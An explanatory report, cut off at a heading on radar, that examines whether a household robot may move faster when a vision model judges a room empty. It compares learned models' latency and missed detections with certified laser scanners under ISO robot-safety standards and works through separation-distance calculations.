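# Can a Robot Move Faster Because an AI Model Judges the Room Empty?

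## When a robot may speed up because no one is near

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) protects people from a robot by limiting its speed based on its distance from the nearest person. The robot may move fast while everyone is far away, but it must slow down as someone approaches and stop before touching them. In factories, a sensor built and certified for the purpose detects where people are. Learned models can now classify a room as empty from a camera image, which raises the question of whether a robot could be allowed to move faster on that basis.

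A robot that tidies a kitchen might have one arm, limited to 250 millimetres per second in slow mode and one metre per second in fast mode. Every half second, its software sends a camera image to a model that judges whether anyone is in the room. If the model judges the room empty, the controller switches to fast mode. A one-metre reach then takes one second instead of four, and the arm has sixteen times the kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. If a child is sitting behind the counter, out of the camera's view, the arm keeps its fast limit until a later image shows the child.

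The robot is invented, but it is easy to see why someone would want a fast mode. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X, as soft-bodied and slow-moving, with four hours of work in a battery charge. Moving slowly means the robot gets less done in those four hours, without protecting anyone when the house is empty.

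### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Most of the kitchen robot's software doesn't meet that definition. If the grip control fails, for example, a cup breaks. But the speed limit is a safety function, because its failure could send the arm into a person at full speed. Once the model's answer sets the speed limit, the model is part of that safety function too, even if its developers built it for another purpose.

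ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), grades safety functions on five performance levels (PL), from a to e, according to how often per hour they fail dangerously. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial control equipment, a function at PL a fails dangerously once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly once every fourteen months to eleven years of continuous running. PL e has the lowest failure rate, and PL d is usual for robots. The rate depends on how reliable the components are, how well the system detects its own faults, the design process and the conditions of use. Designers determine the level a function needs by estimating the risk, and ISO concedes that these estimates vary because the criteria are partly subjective.

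### Keeping apart, or touching softly

The main alternative to SSM is power and force limiting (PFL), which permits contact but keeps it too weak to injure. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors, describes two ways to do this. A manufacturer can build a robot with so little payload or speed that it can't transfer a dangerous amount of energy. Or the control system can limit the force, for instance by using torque sensors in every joint to slow or stop the arm.

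Whether contact is weak enough depends on how it happens. An arm that bumps a shoulder and pushes it aside does less harm than one that pins a hand against a table, so engineers check free and trapped contact separately. OSHA's guidance is to prevent or avoid any contact with the face, temples and throat. Because of these restrictions, robots under PFL usually run far slower than their motors allow.

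Unlike PFL, SSM works only if the system knows where people are. OSHA reports that installers commonly combine the two, so that the robot runs fast when no workers are nearby and, when someone comes close, slows to a speed at which contact would be tolerable. The kitchen robot has the same design. Its fast mode protects only the people the system has detected. Its slow mode also protects a person whom every sensor has missed, provided the designers have chosen the speed and padding well.

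Researchers have already used learned models to control the switch between speeds. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) mounted a colour-and-depth camera over a workspace where a KUKA arm drove screws, and used neural networks to locate the worker's body. The arm kept its higher speed while the worker was far enough away and slowed to a PFL speed when the worker came too near. Cycle times fell by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, though that is the best result from one task with few participants. Bricher and Müller call the work a feasibility study, not a certified or deployable system. Their result suggests that detecting more reliably that no one is near could save minutes in each hour, even in a factory that already runs well.

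### Rules written for workplaces

For most of the history of industrial robots, the safeguard was a fence. The introduction to ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) says that installations traditionally kept operators out of the area while the robot was active, which ruled out many jobs that need human intervention. This technical specification gave the first detailed international guidance on letting people and robots share a workspace. It described four methods: speed and separation monitoring (SSM), power and force limiting (PFL), guiding the robot by hand, and a monitored stop, in which the robot stays powered but still while a person is in the space. It also warned that the integrity of the safety-related control system matters most when the system controls speed and force.

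In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer ships it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Part 2 took in most of ISO/TS 15066. SSM now has its own clause there and a binding annex on the separation distance, which adds up how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot has stopped. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 but marks it as due for revision, and *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry at the German standards institute DIN, shows that a successor has been under way since June 2025. The successor's title concerns biomechanical thresholds for physical contact, so it bears on PFL more than on SSM.

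The new edition also changed how designers choose a performance level. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, says in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the old edition required PL d for all safety functions. The new edition sets a default for each function: PL c for the emergency stop, PL d for the protective stop that a presence sensor triggers, and PL d for holding the robot to reduced speed, which may not exceed 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. Umbreit describes the annex with these values as informative, but the standard's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

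ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that only an application can be collaborative, since the risk depends on the task as much as on the arm. The same kind of work carries a different risk with a small hot metal bolt than with a large box of paper tissues. By the same reasoning, no camera model could be safe for robots in general. Someone would have to show that a model is safe for a given arm, load and room.

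These standards do not cover robots in home kitchens. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes "consumer products, as this is household use to which the public can have access". It excludes service robots for the same reason, and does not cover hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". Part 1 (ISO, 2025) also excludes household products and service robots. The committee wrote for working adults in places that the public cannot enter or would not normally be expected to enter. OSHA also expects workers to be trained, including cleaners and warehouse staff who only pass the robot's perimeter.

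ISO 10218-2 would largely cover a warehouse version of the kitchen robot, because warehouses count as industrial environments and an arm on a mobile base counts as an industrial robot. Other standards cover the hazards of the base driving around. The kitchen robot's designers can still borrow from ISO 10218-2, and ISO remarked in 2016 that the principles of ISO/TS 15066 may be useful outside industry. But the designers would be applying a method meant for trained adults to toddlers and guests.

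### What "no one is there" rests on

Every speed-up under SSM already depends on a finding that some space is free of people. According to OSHA, a robot that has stopped for an intruder may resume once all workers have left and the protective device detects no further intrusion. A robot in a monitored stop may restart automatically if there is assurance that the space holds no workers, which requires continued detection inside the space. In a fenced cell, a person often checks that the cell is empty, shuts the gate and presses reset. Letting a robot speed up because a learned model reports an empty room would give it a permission that robots have had for years, but on different evidence.

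Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the laser scanners, camera systems and pressure-sensitive floors then on the market detect obstacles but can hardly tell people from things. A robot therefore slows for a driverless cart delivering parts as it would for a worker. Himmelsbach and colleagues considered this wasteful and proposed using thermal cameras to tell people from machines, with a shorter separation distance for machines. In their measurements, the cameras detected a person at up to four metres, though clothing and helmets weakened the heat signal.

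The scanner's crudeness is an advantage for safety. A clear field supports the conclusion that nothing is there, and therefore no person, whatever they might be wearing or doing, provided the scanner is installed so that its field covers the places where a person could be. A learned model supports the weaker conclusion that things are there but none of them is a person. It may fail to recognize an odd-looking person and leave the robot running fast, whereas a scanner that detects an odd object slows the robot unnecessarily.

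A kitchen always has objects in it, however. A sensor that reports every chair as an intruder would keep a household robot in slow mode all day, unless someone first taught it which shapes to ignore. A learned model is attractive in a home because it can tell a person from a chair, but the robot could speed up near someone if the model mistakes a person for a chair.

An absence judgment is the model's output that no person is in a given space. A wrong absence judgment is the dangerous error, because it means the model has missed a person. A false alarm, in which the model reports a person who isn't there, wastes time but hurts no one.

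Either of two kinds of model could supply the judgment. A person detector is a neural network trained to mark the people in an image. For each person, it outputs a rectangle, given by its centre, width and height, and a score for how well the contents fit the category. It has no output for "nobody", so the software judges that no one is present when the list of rectangles is empty. Whether the list is empty depends on the minimum score the designer sets, because the software discards rectangles that score below it.

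A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. An engineer can ask it in plain words whether anyone is in the room, and can add that a foot sticking out from under a blanket counts, without retraining it. The answer won't include a position unless the question asks for one, so a plain "no one is here" is enough to choose between a fast and a slow mode but doesn't provide the continuous distance measurements that full SSM needs. Bricher and Müller got their distances by matching the networks' output to the camera's depth readings.

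### Three places for the model

How much harm a missed person can lead to depends on where the designer puts the model in the control system.

In the mildest arrangement, the model can slow the robot but never speed it up. A certified sensor sets the maximum speed, and the model can only reduce it, for example when it detects someone walking towards the work area. If the model misses that person, the robot continues at a speed the sensor already allowed. This holds only if the fast speed would be permissible with the model switched off. If a designer makes fast mode the default and leaves out the sensor, the model has to do the sensor's job, even if the designer describes it as an extra layer of protection.

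In the replacement role, the robot speeds up or slows down based only on the model's output, as in Bricher and Müller's experiment. If the model misses a person while the arm is moving fast, no second device will stop it. The model carries out the safety function alone, so it would have to meet the performance level that the function requires.

Mode selection looks like a compromise between the two. The model chooses fast or slow, and a certified sensor at the entrance still stops the robot if anyone comes in. This works well for people who arrive after the switch, because the sensor detects them regardless of the model's judgment. But it doesn't protect anyone who was already inside. A child behind the counter or a technician crouching behind a rack crosses no beam, so the absence judgment is their only protection when the robot speeds up. Factory engineers know this problem from fenced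 cells, and ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on people trapped inside the safeguarded space and on unexpected restarts.

A certified sensor that covered the whole interior would close the gap, but there would then be little need for the model, because the sensor's own clear signal could select fast mode. The model would be useful only when the sensor detected something in the room and the model judged it to be a laundry basket, for example, rather than a person. Letting the robot speed up on that judgment means automatically suspending the protective device for a time, which engineers call muting. The model is back in the replacement role during that suspension.

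## The safe distance, and how an old or slow judgment changes it

Under SSM, the protective separation distance is the shortest distance to a person at which the robot can still stop in time. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the formula for it from ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance at the present moment. If the nearest person is closer than that, the robot has to start braking. The six terms are all lengths:

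- Sh is how far the person can move while the system reacts and the robot stops.
- Sr is how far the robot moves towards the person while the system reacts, before it starts braking.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far part of the body can get past the edge of the sensing field before the sensor responds. A hand can slip some way between two light beams, for example.
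- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The reaction time runs until braking starts, so it includes the time for the camera to take an image, the software to process it and the controller to act on the result. Marvel and Norcross (2016) analysed and tested the formula for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. They describe SSM as a function provided by "external, intelligent observer systems", so the delays and errors of those systems go into the formula along with the robot's own.

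Suppose a person walks towards the kitchen robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. If the last three terms add 0.3 metres in total, the protective separation distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres.

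If a slow model raises the reaction time to 2 seconds, the person can walk 3.84 metres in the 2.4 seconds before the arm stops. The arm travels 2.0 metres before it starts braking. The safe distance is then 6.3 metres, which is more than many rooms allow. Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres, because both the person and the arm keep moving. Better brakes would not help much, since even an arm that stopped instantly would shorten the distance by only 0.84 metres.

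A designer could shorten the safe distance in two ways. The first is to measure from the outer edge of the arm's reach and leave out the arm's movement, because an arm with a one-metre reach on a stationary base can't travel 2 metres towards most people. Everyone would still have to be at least 4.1 metres from that edge, to cover the person's 3.84 metres of movement and the 0.3-metre allowance. The second is to count only the time until the arm has dropped to slow mode, if contact at that speed is tolerable. With steady braking, this shortens the distance by less than 0.2 metres.

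### Walking speed

The 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place a safeguard. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 2.0 metres per second for a reaching arm and 1.6 for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the lower speed but must still use at least 500 millimetres.

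ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) gave guidance for typical approaches and left out running, jumping and falling. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also leaves them out. ISO describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and adds that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The standard covers only people aged 14 and older.

Some equipment has the same limit. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists the scanner's minimum detectable object size only for objects moving at 1.6 metres per second or slower. In a home, a child may well run into the kitchen. At a jogging speed of 3 metres per second, the distance in the example rises from 1.4 to 2.1 metres, or from 6.3 to 9.7 metres with the 2-second reaction.

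The current edition did add a calculation for hazards that move, which suits robots better than the older method for fixed machines. Pilz gives it as S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z. K is the person's speed, T is the whole time until the machine stops, DDS is the reaching distance and Z covers supplements such as measurement uncertainty. SM is the machine's own movement:

SM = v0 × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × t²

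Here v0 is the starting speed, d the deceleration, tm the braking time, a the possible acceleration and t the response time of the safety control system. For an arm moving at a steady 1.0 metre per second that brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds, SM is 0.3 metres. This equals the sum of Sr and Ss, so the newer formula also gives 1.4 metres. The acceleration term matters when a robot has just switched to fast mode, because the arm may still be speeding up while the system reacts to someone.

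### How long "empty" stays true

A judgment that the room is empty describes the room when the camera took the image. Someone could walk in immediately afterwards, so the judgment is useful only until that person could get too close to the robot.

Suppose the only doorway is 4 metres from the arm, and a person steps through it just after the exposure. If T is the time from the exposure until the arm starts braking, the example's figures give:

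1.6 × (T + 0.4) + 1.0 × T + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4

T comes to 1.1 seconds. Once the latest image showing an empty room is older than that, a person could have come in and could reach the arm before it stops, so the arm has to start braking. If the doorway were 2 metres away, T would be 0.3 seconds.

A judgment's period of validity starts when the camera takes the image, not when the model answers. If that period is 1.1 seconds, a model that takes 0.8 seconds gives an answer that is valid for another 0.3 seconds. If the model takes 1.6 seconds, the answer has already expired when it arrives, however accurate it was about the image. The interval between images also counts. The kitchen robot takes an image every half second, so just before a new answer arrives, the age of the image behind the old one is the processing time plus half a second. This leaves the model 0.6 seconds to process each image.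 If a person jogs in at 3 metres per second, the judgment expires after just under 0.6 seconds, which leaves the model less than a tenth of a second.

A timer can enforce the limit. Robots already use such timers for movement commands. *ASENA* (2026) describes a navigation system for the Unitree G1 humanoid in which a velocity command expires after 2 seconds. The same settings limit the robot's walking speed to 0.35 metres per second. A timer for fast mode would have to be shorter and start when the camera takes the image. If the model's answer then came late, the robot would slow down unnecessarily, but it would not keep its speed on the basis of an old image.

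A quick answer can also rest on old evidence. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) describes a system that searches a robot's stored images for an object and can answer that it isn't there. The robot spent about 15 minutes covering about 150 square metres, taking an image every two seconds. A query takes less than two seconds, but the images behind the answer may be 15 minutes old. That is reasonable for finding a mug, but a person could walk more than a kilometre in that time.

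Stored maps have a similar weakness. In *LocalNav*, Baumann, Boyle and colleagues (2026) combined a continuously updated map of rooms and objects with occasional queries to a VLM. They point out that the map can record a chair but can't show on its own whether someone is sitting on it. Confirming that requires another VLM query, and their robot makes few, so it may miss such details on the way.

### How quickly scanners and models answer

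A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. SICK's *NANS3-AAAZ30AN1* (2026), the data sheet for a scanner rated PL d, lists a response time of 70 milliseconds. SICK's *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1* (2026) lists 95 milliseconds for a scanner with a 4-metre protective field. Scanners can be slow too, and Keyence lists times from 80 milliseconds to 1.4 seconds, depending on the mode and the number of scans. But the installer knows the response time in advance and can put it into the formula.

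VLMs usually take longer because they generate an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) timed the whole path from a camera frame on a Unitree G1 to the text answer. A model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took 1.60 seconds on an edge server close to the robot and 1.69 seconds in the cloud. On the edge server, generating the text took more than 85% of that time. A model with 2 billion parameters took less than half as long as the cloud model, but only 77% of its answers to questions about a laboratory and the people in it were correct. It did comparatively well on questions about whether people were present.

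Baumann and colleagues tested a longer task, answering navigation queries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large cloud model, took 10.9 seconds on average over 475 queries. A model with 4 billion parameters took about 29 seconds per query on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. They cut this to about 7 seconds by training the model to answer briefly and compressing it. A question about whether anyone is present needs only a short answer, which would save most of that time. But before compression, processing the prompt alone took about 2.2 seconds. Their prompt included lists of rooms and objects, so a shorter one would help.

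Newer hardware and smaller models come closer to the deadline. On the G1's Jetson Thor, the 4-billion-parameter navigation model in *ASENA* took 2.74 seconds per call, and 0.88 seconds in its fastest compressed form. Compression also changed which paths the model chose. On 256 test inputs, two compressed versions chose exactly the same path as the original 75% and 83% of the time. A designer who compresses a model to meet a deadline therefore has to test whether the compressed version misses people.

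In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a one-sentence scene description in 150 milliseconds from a model with only 256 million parameters, also on a Jetson Orin. A single-token movement command took 51 milliseconds. These times exclude camera exposure and data transfer. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) lists median times on a Jetson Thor of 77 milliseconds for X-VLA and 523 milliseconds for FastWAM, which output robot movements instead of descriptions.

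The table below uses some of these times as the reaction time in the worked example. It leaves out the wait for the next image and any unmeasured delay, so the real distances would be longer.

| What supplies the answer | Time | Distance needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety laser scanner | 0.07 s | 1.3 m |
| 256-million-parameter model on the robot | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
| 4-billion-parameter model on the robot, compressed | 0.88 s | 3.4 m |
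| 11-billion-parameter model on an edge server | 1.60 s | 5.3 m |
| 4-billion-parameter model on the robot, uncompressed | 2.74 s | 8.3 m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cloud | 10.9 s | 29 m |

The safe distance also has to be based on the longest response time rather than a typical one. ISO defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum, and Pilz instructs designers who measure the overall response time to use the highest of ten measurements. Gemini's response times had a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds, so some answers took far longer than the average. Learned models are not inherently slow, however. A small model on the robot can return an answer within the 1.1 seconds, though its speed doesn't help if the answer is wrong.

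### A fast sensor at the door

A slow model might be acceptable for mode selection if there is a fast certified sensor at every entrance. The robot has enough distance to respond to people who come in after it switches to fast mode, because with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds it needs 1.4 metres, and the doorway is 4 metres away. The model's judgment also doesn't become out of date just because time passes. If the room was empty when the camera took the image and nobody has crossed an entrance since, the room is still empty ten minutes later.

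However, the entrance sensors have to be active from the exposure onwards, because someone could walk 16 metres during a ten-second wait for a cloud model's answer. Any crossing during that wait must cancel the answer. The sensors also have to cover every way in, including the back door and any hatch large enough for a child. After someone leaves, the system needs a new absence judgment, because a simple light beam can't show whether a second person stayed behind.

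An entrance sensor doesn't help protect a person who was already inside, and it can make a wrong judgment that the room is empty last longer. Without the sensor, the judgment expires after about a second, and the next image offers another chance to detect the person. With it, the designer may query the model only once and keep the robot in fast mode until someone crosses an entrance. A child asleep behind the counter could stay there for an hour without triggering the sensor. Repeating the query would help only if a later image, or the model's answer to it, was different.

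ISO 13855 treats this as a separate problem from distance. ISO lists "the possible presence of a person between the safeguard and the hazard zone" among the points to consider when placing a safeguard. The current edition also has rules for placing reset and start controls where people inside the safeguarded space can't reach them. Whoever presses the button is then standing outside and can check that the space is clear. In the kitchen, the model would do that check instead.

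ISO also states that its separation distances do not apply to safeguards used only to sense presence. A longer distance to the doorway does not protect someone already beside the arm.

### A missed person has no distance

The formula has a term for uncertainty in a detected person's position, but none for the chance that the person is not detected. If a sensor places someone 3 metres away and could be wrong by 0.1 metres, Zd adds 0.1 metres to Sp. If the model detects nobody, the controller has no distance to compare with Sp, so the robot stays in fast mode however large Sp is. ISO 13855 defines "speed and separation control" as a safety function that adjusts the machine's speed or path based on the "detected position" of parts of the body, so it too relies on the person being detected.

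This is reasonable for a formula about distance. Designers use it to calculate how far away a person must be when the sensor detects them, and they rely on the sensor's certification for the detection itself. A learned model can run without fault, answer in time and still miss a person, so the probability of a miss needs its own estimate.

The formula can account for misses that only delay detection. Suppose a model misses a walking person in three images, half a second apart, and detects them in the fourth. The misses add 1.5 seconds to the reaction time and 3.9 metres to the protective separation distance. But if the model misses the person in every image, the robot never reacts, so no distance is long enough.

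## What a safety-rated presence sensor guarantees

Designers who use the distance formula can assume detection works because they buy a sensor certified for it. A safety-rated presence sensor is built and certified to a stated performance level, and it reports "occupied" when it finds a fault in itself. The usual choice is a safety laser scanner. Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR* defines this as a scanner that an outside body has certified to both performance level d (PL d) and a standard for protective sensors. PL d concerns how rarely the device breaks, and the sensor standard covers what size of object it detects when it works, but neither requires it to recognize a person.

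### How a laser scanner checks a space

SICK's *microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the manual for a scanner rated PL d, explains how it detects objects. The scanner emits infrared pulses and times their reflections. A pulse takes 20 nanoseconds to reach an object 3 metres away and return. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses into a flat fan of up to 275 degrees, and each turn takes 30 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the setting. At the slower setting the pulses are 0.39 degrees apart, or 27 millimetres at a distance of 4 metres, so a leg 70 millimetres wide can't fit between them.

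The installer draws a protective field on a plan of the area. The field can extend up to 4 or 5.5 metres from the scanner, depending on the model. The scanner signals a stop when it measures an object inside the field. By default it must detect the object in two scans, which gives a response time of 70 milliseconds (two scans of 30 milliseconds each, plus 10 for processing). Requiring more scans makes false stops less likely, but SICK tells installers to stay with two when the field guards a doorway, because a person could otherwise pass through undetected.

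The installer also sets the resolution, which is the diameter of the smallest object the scanner must detect reliably and ranges from 30 to 200 millimetres. Detecting a hand requires a resolution of 40 millimetres or finer, and a leg 70 or finer, while 200 is enough for a whole body passing through a doorway. To check the setting, an inspector holds a matt black cylinder of that diameter at points around the edge of the field, and the scanner must detect it at every point. SICK requires this check at least once a year. Black surfaces are hard to detect because they reflect so little light, but the scanner can detect surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8% of it.

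### Why a broken scanner reads as occupied

The scanner signals "clear" by holding two separate outputs at about 24 volts. It drops the voltage when something enters the field or when it finds a fault, and the machine must stop if either output is low. Cutting an output cable has the same effect, because the voltage no longer reaches the machine. A break in the ground wire can leave a tiny leakage current in the output cable, so SICK requires the controller to treat that current as "off".

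An output stuck at 24 volts would be more dangerous, because nobody would notice until someone walked in and the robot kept going. The scanner therefore switches each output off about four times a second, for at most 300 microseconds, and checks that the voltage disappears. The machine's controller has to ignore interruptions this short.

The scanner also checks its view. Its cover can be up to 30% dirty without impairing detection, if the dirt is even, but heavier dirt makes the scanner switch its outputs off. It also switches them off if it detects no surface within 40 metres across 90 degrees or more of the fan, because someone may have tampered with it. A scanner that guards a doorway can also compare the door frame and floor with a stored outline, and switch its outputs off if a knock has moved the scanner.

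A "clear" signal therefore depends on every part working. A camera connected to a learned model doesn't have this property by default. If the lens is covered or the video has frozen on an old frame, the image may contain no person, and the model would be correct to report that the image shows nobody. Engineers can build in checks for dark and frozen images, but they have to test them too.

### What PL d promises

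A safety function at PL d has a dangerous hardware failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. For a single device running continuously, that is one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years on average. SICK gives a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for its scanner, which is slightly better than the PL d range, but a higher level also depends on the design. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 scanners running around the clock would have about 0.7 dangerous failures a year.

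exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), issued for an ultrasonic sensor called ADAR, breaks such a rate down. The sensor's parts fail in a potentially dangerous way about 2,951 times per billion hours, or once in 39 years. The self-checks detect 2,801 of those failures. The other 150 per billion hours make up the certified rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without its self-checks, the sensor would come nowhere near PL d.

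None of these figures measures how often the scanner detects people. If someone lies on the floor below the beam, a fully working scanner misses them and keeps both outputs on. This miss does not count as a hardware failure, however often it happens. A designer who sets PL d as the target for a learned model must therefore first decide what counts as a failure of the model.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has separate standards for detection. IEC 61496-3, which covers laser scanners and similar devices, defines detection capability as the "ability to detect the specified test pieces in the specified detection zone" (IEC, 2025). Laboratories test this ability under interference from lamps, bright backgrounds and other scanners. An annex relates the accuracy of a device's measurements to its probability of detection, but only for test pieces under specified conditions.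 The standard does not cover outdoor use or "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected".

The guarantee also depends on correct installation. The German accident insurers' association DGUV warns that reflectivity, distance, temperature and ageing can distort a scanner's measurements. Users are protected against the combined effect only if they add the extra distances that the manufacturer specifies. SICK, for example, specifies an extra 350 millimetres if there is a retroreflector, such as a high-visibility vest, near the field.

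### Standards for new kinds of sensor

Sensors that work on other principles need other tests. In Wessling (2026), *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, Sonair chief executive Knut Sandven explains that a black cylinder is a poor test for a sensor that uses sound, because detection depends on how well an object reflects sound and how large it appears to the sensor. Sonair therefore used IEC 62998, a newer framework that isn't tied to one technology, to define how it would prove acoustic detection. Sandven says the documents for the assessors ran to many thousands of pages.

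IEC TS 62998-1, the 2019 specification, also covers sensors that protect people by distinguishing them from other objects. It notes that a sensor in a public place may need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people. A companion document, IEC TS 62998-3, gives guidance on choosing, for each sensing technology, test objects whose physical properties represent people.

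A full international standard is due to replace the 2019 specification, and voting on the draft closed in May 2026. The draft, IEC's *Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* (2026), contains a table of minimum decision probabilities and an annex on children's body sizes, including chest depth. A minimum decision probability is much closer to what a learned model needs than a hardware failure rate is, because it applies to the sensor's decisions rather than its electronics.

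### "Nothing is there" and "no person is there"

If a scanner detects nothing in its field, nobody is standing there, because a standing person's legs are at least 70 millimetres thick and the scanner detects any object of that size. Inspectors can test it with a cylinder because the scanner responds to a leg and a cylinder in the same way.

This argument holds even when a person's posture is unfamiliar, as long as part of their body crosses the beam. Someone crawling backwards under a tablecloth, or carrying a box that hides their head and chest, still reflects the pulses.

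The argument for a learned model has an additional step, because after the camera captures the person, the model has to classify that part of the image as a person. A test on thousands of photographs shows how often it does so for people like those in the photographs. The test is weaker evidence about a person in a posture that the photographs lack, because the model's answer depends on appearance in ways that no one can reduce to a diameter and a reflectivity. The model may well classify that person correctly, but the test doesn't guarantee it.

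The safety argument for the scanner also fails when its assumptions don't hold. SICK warns that the scanner doesn't detect transparent objects, and that a retroreflector behind the field can delay or prevent detection of a person in front of the reflector. But an installer can look for mirrors and reflectors before the robot runs, while nobody can inspect a kitchen and list every scene that a model will misclassify.

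The scanner also stops the robot for carts and boxes, and sometimes for things below the set resolution. It must detect a 70-millimetre object, but a chair leg 40 millimetres wide may also trigger a stop. SICK tells installers to keep even cables out of the field. The kitchen's owner could redraw the field around the chairs, but then the robot would stop whenever someone moved one, and a child could sit undetected in the spaces left out of the field.

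### What a flat field misses

A scanner checks a single plane, so whether it detects a person depends on the plane's height. For a scanner with a resolution of 70 millimetres, SICK requires the plane to be at least 300 millimetres above the floor, because lower beams could pass on either side of an ankle. But if the plane is higher than 300 millimetres, people can crawl under it, and the installer has to prevent that by other means. For scanners on vehicles, SICK states that the plane reliably detects people lying down only if it is no higher than 200 millimetres.

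Lowering the plane comes at a cost. For heights below 300 millimetres, SICK gives the coarsest permissible resolution as:

resolution = height / 15 + 50 mm

At a height of 200 millimetres this gives 63 millimetres, so the installer has to choose the next finer setting, 50 millimetres. The field then reaches at most 3.5 metres instead of 5.5. Even at that height, the plane might pass over a small child lying flat, because a child's chest is shallower than an adult's.

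A scanner can't detect anyone behind a solid object such as the kitchen counter, and one that guards only the doorway can't detect a person already inside.

For such cases, SICK describes a restart interlock. When someone enters the field, the outputs switch off, and they stay off after the field clears. A person outside has to press a reset button, and a separate command then starts the machine. Like ISO 13855, SICK requires the button to be out of reach from inside. Whoever presses it must also be able to see all of the hazardous area. ABB's *Orion1 Extended Quick Guide* (2015) has similar instructions for a light-beam safeguard, including a check of the area at every reset.

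SICK permits an automatic reset only if people can't be in the area without triggering the device, or if something else ensures that nobody is there during or after the reset.

The human check that a learned model would replace is also a judgment that nobody is there, and it has no performance level. A tired operator can overlook a colleague behind a rack, but an operator can also walk around the rack and call out before pressing the button, which a fixed camera can't do. A fair comparison would compare the model with operators doing the whole check, not with an ideal sensor that sees everything.

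### Three-dimensional cameras and lidar

A sensor that measures distances in three dimensions can cover some of the space above and below the plane. A time-of-flight camera measures distance at every pixel, and a 3D lidar scans several planes with laser light. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), the company's robot safety engineer Markus Bechtel counts cameras among the usual safeguards for robot cells and says 3D vision systems allow new approaches.

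However, the word "3D" doesn't imply a particular rating, so a designer has to check each product. According to Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a protective device's type under IEC 61496-1 is tied to its performance level (PL). A Type 2 device corresponds to PL c, one level below what robots usually need for this function, and it may lose its protective function between periodic self-tests.

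COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot safety project, shows the practical limits of these sensors. Its example lidar measures a grid of 142 by 47 points five times a second. Neighbouring rows or columns of points should be no more than 5 to 6 centimetres apart at the working distance for the sensor to detect an arm. A second sensor can cover blind zones but may slow the system down.

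Such a sensor still detects a motionless person as a solid shape. But the software in COVR's example labels objects as human, robot or static obstacle, then calculates the distance between the robot and the human. If it labelled a seated person as a static obstacle, the robot would not respond to that person, even though the depth measurements were correct. The system would then be relying on its own finding that no person is there, as a learned camera model does. COVR's protocol also assumes that the operator is outside the protected area when first detected, so it doesn't test for someone who was sitting inside from the start.

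### Ultrasound

Sonair's ADAR emits sound instead of light and covers 180 by 180 degrees. In June 2026, exida certified it as PL d, Category 2. Sonair calls it the first ultrasonic sensor to comply with the international standards. Sandven argues that a flat scanner detects a worker's legs but misses the same worker leaning in towards the robot. Sonair sells the alternative, but SICK's own mounting instructions confirm that people can get over or under a flat scanner's detection field.

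ADAR's certified safety function is to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" larger than a given size. It doesn't have to tell them apart, so, like the scanner, it checks whether anything is there. A motionless person counts as an object, and so does a chair. ADAR relies on echoes, and soft materials tend to absorb sound, so a designer would want to test whether it detects a child under a thick blanket. A counter can also block sound, just as it blocks light.

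### Radar that detects breathing

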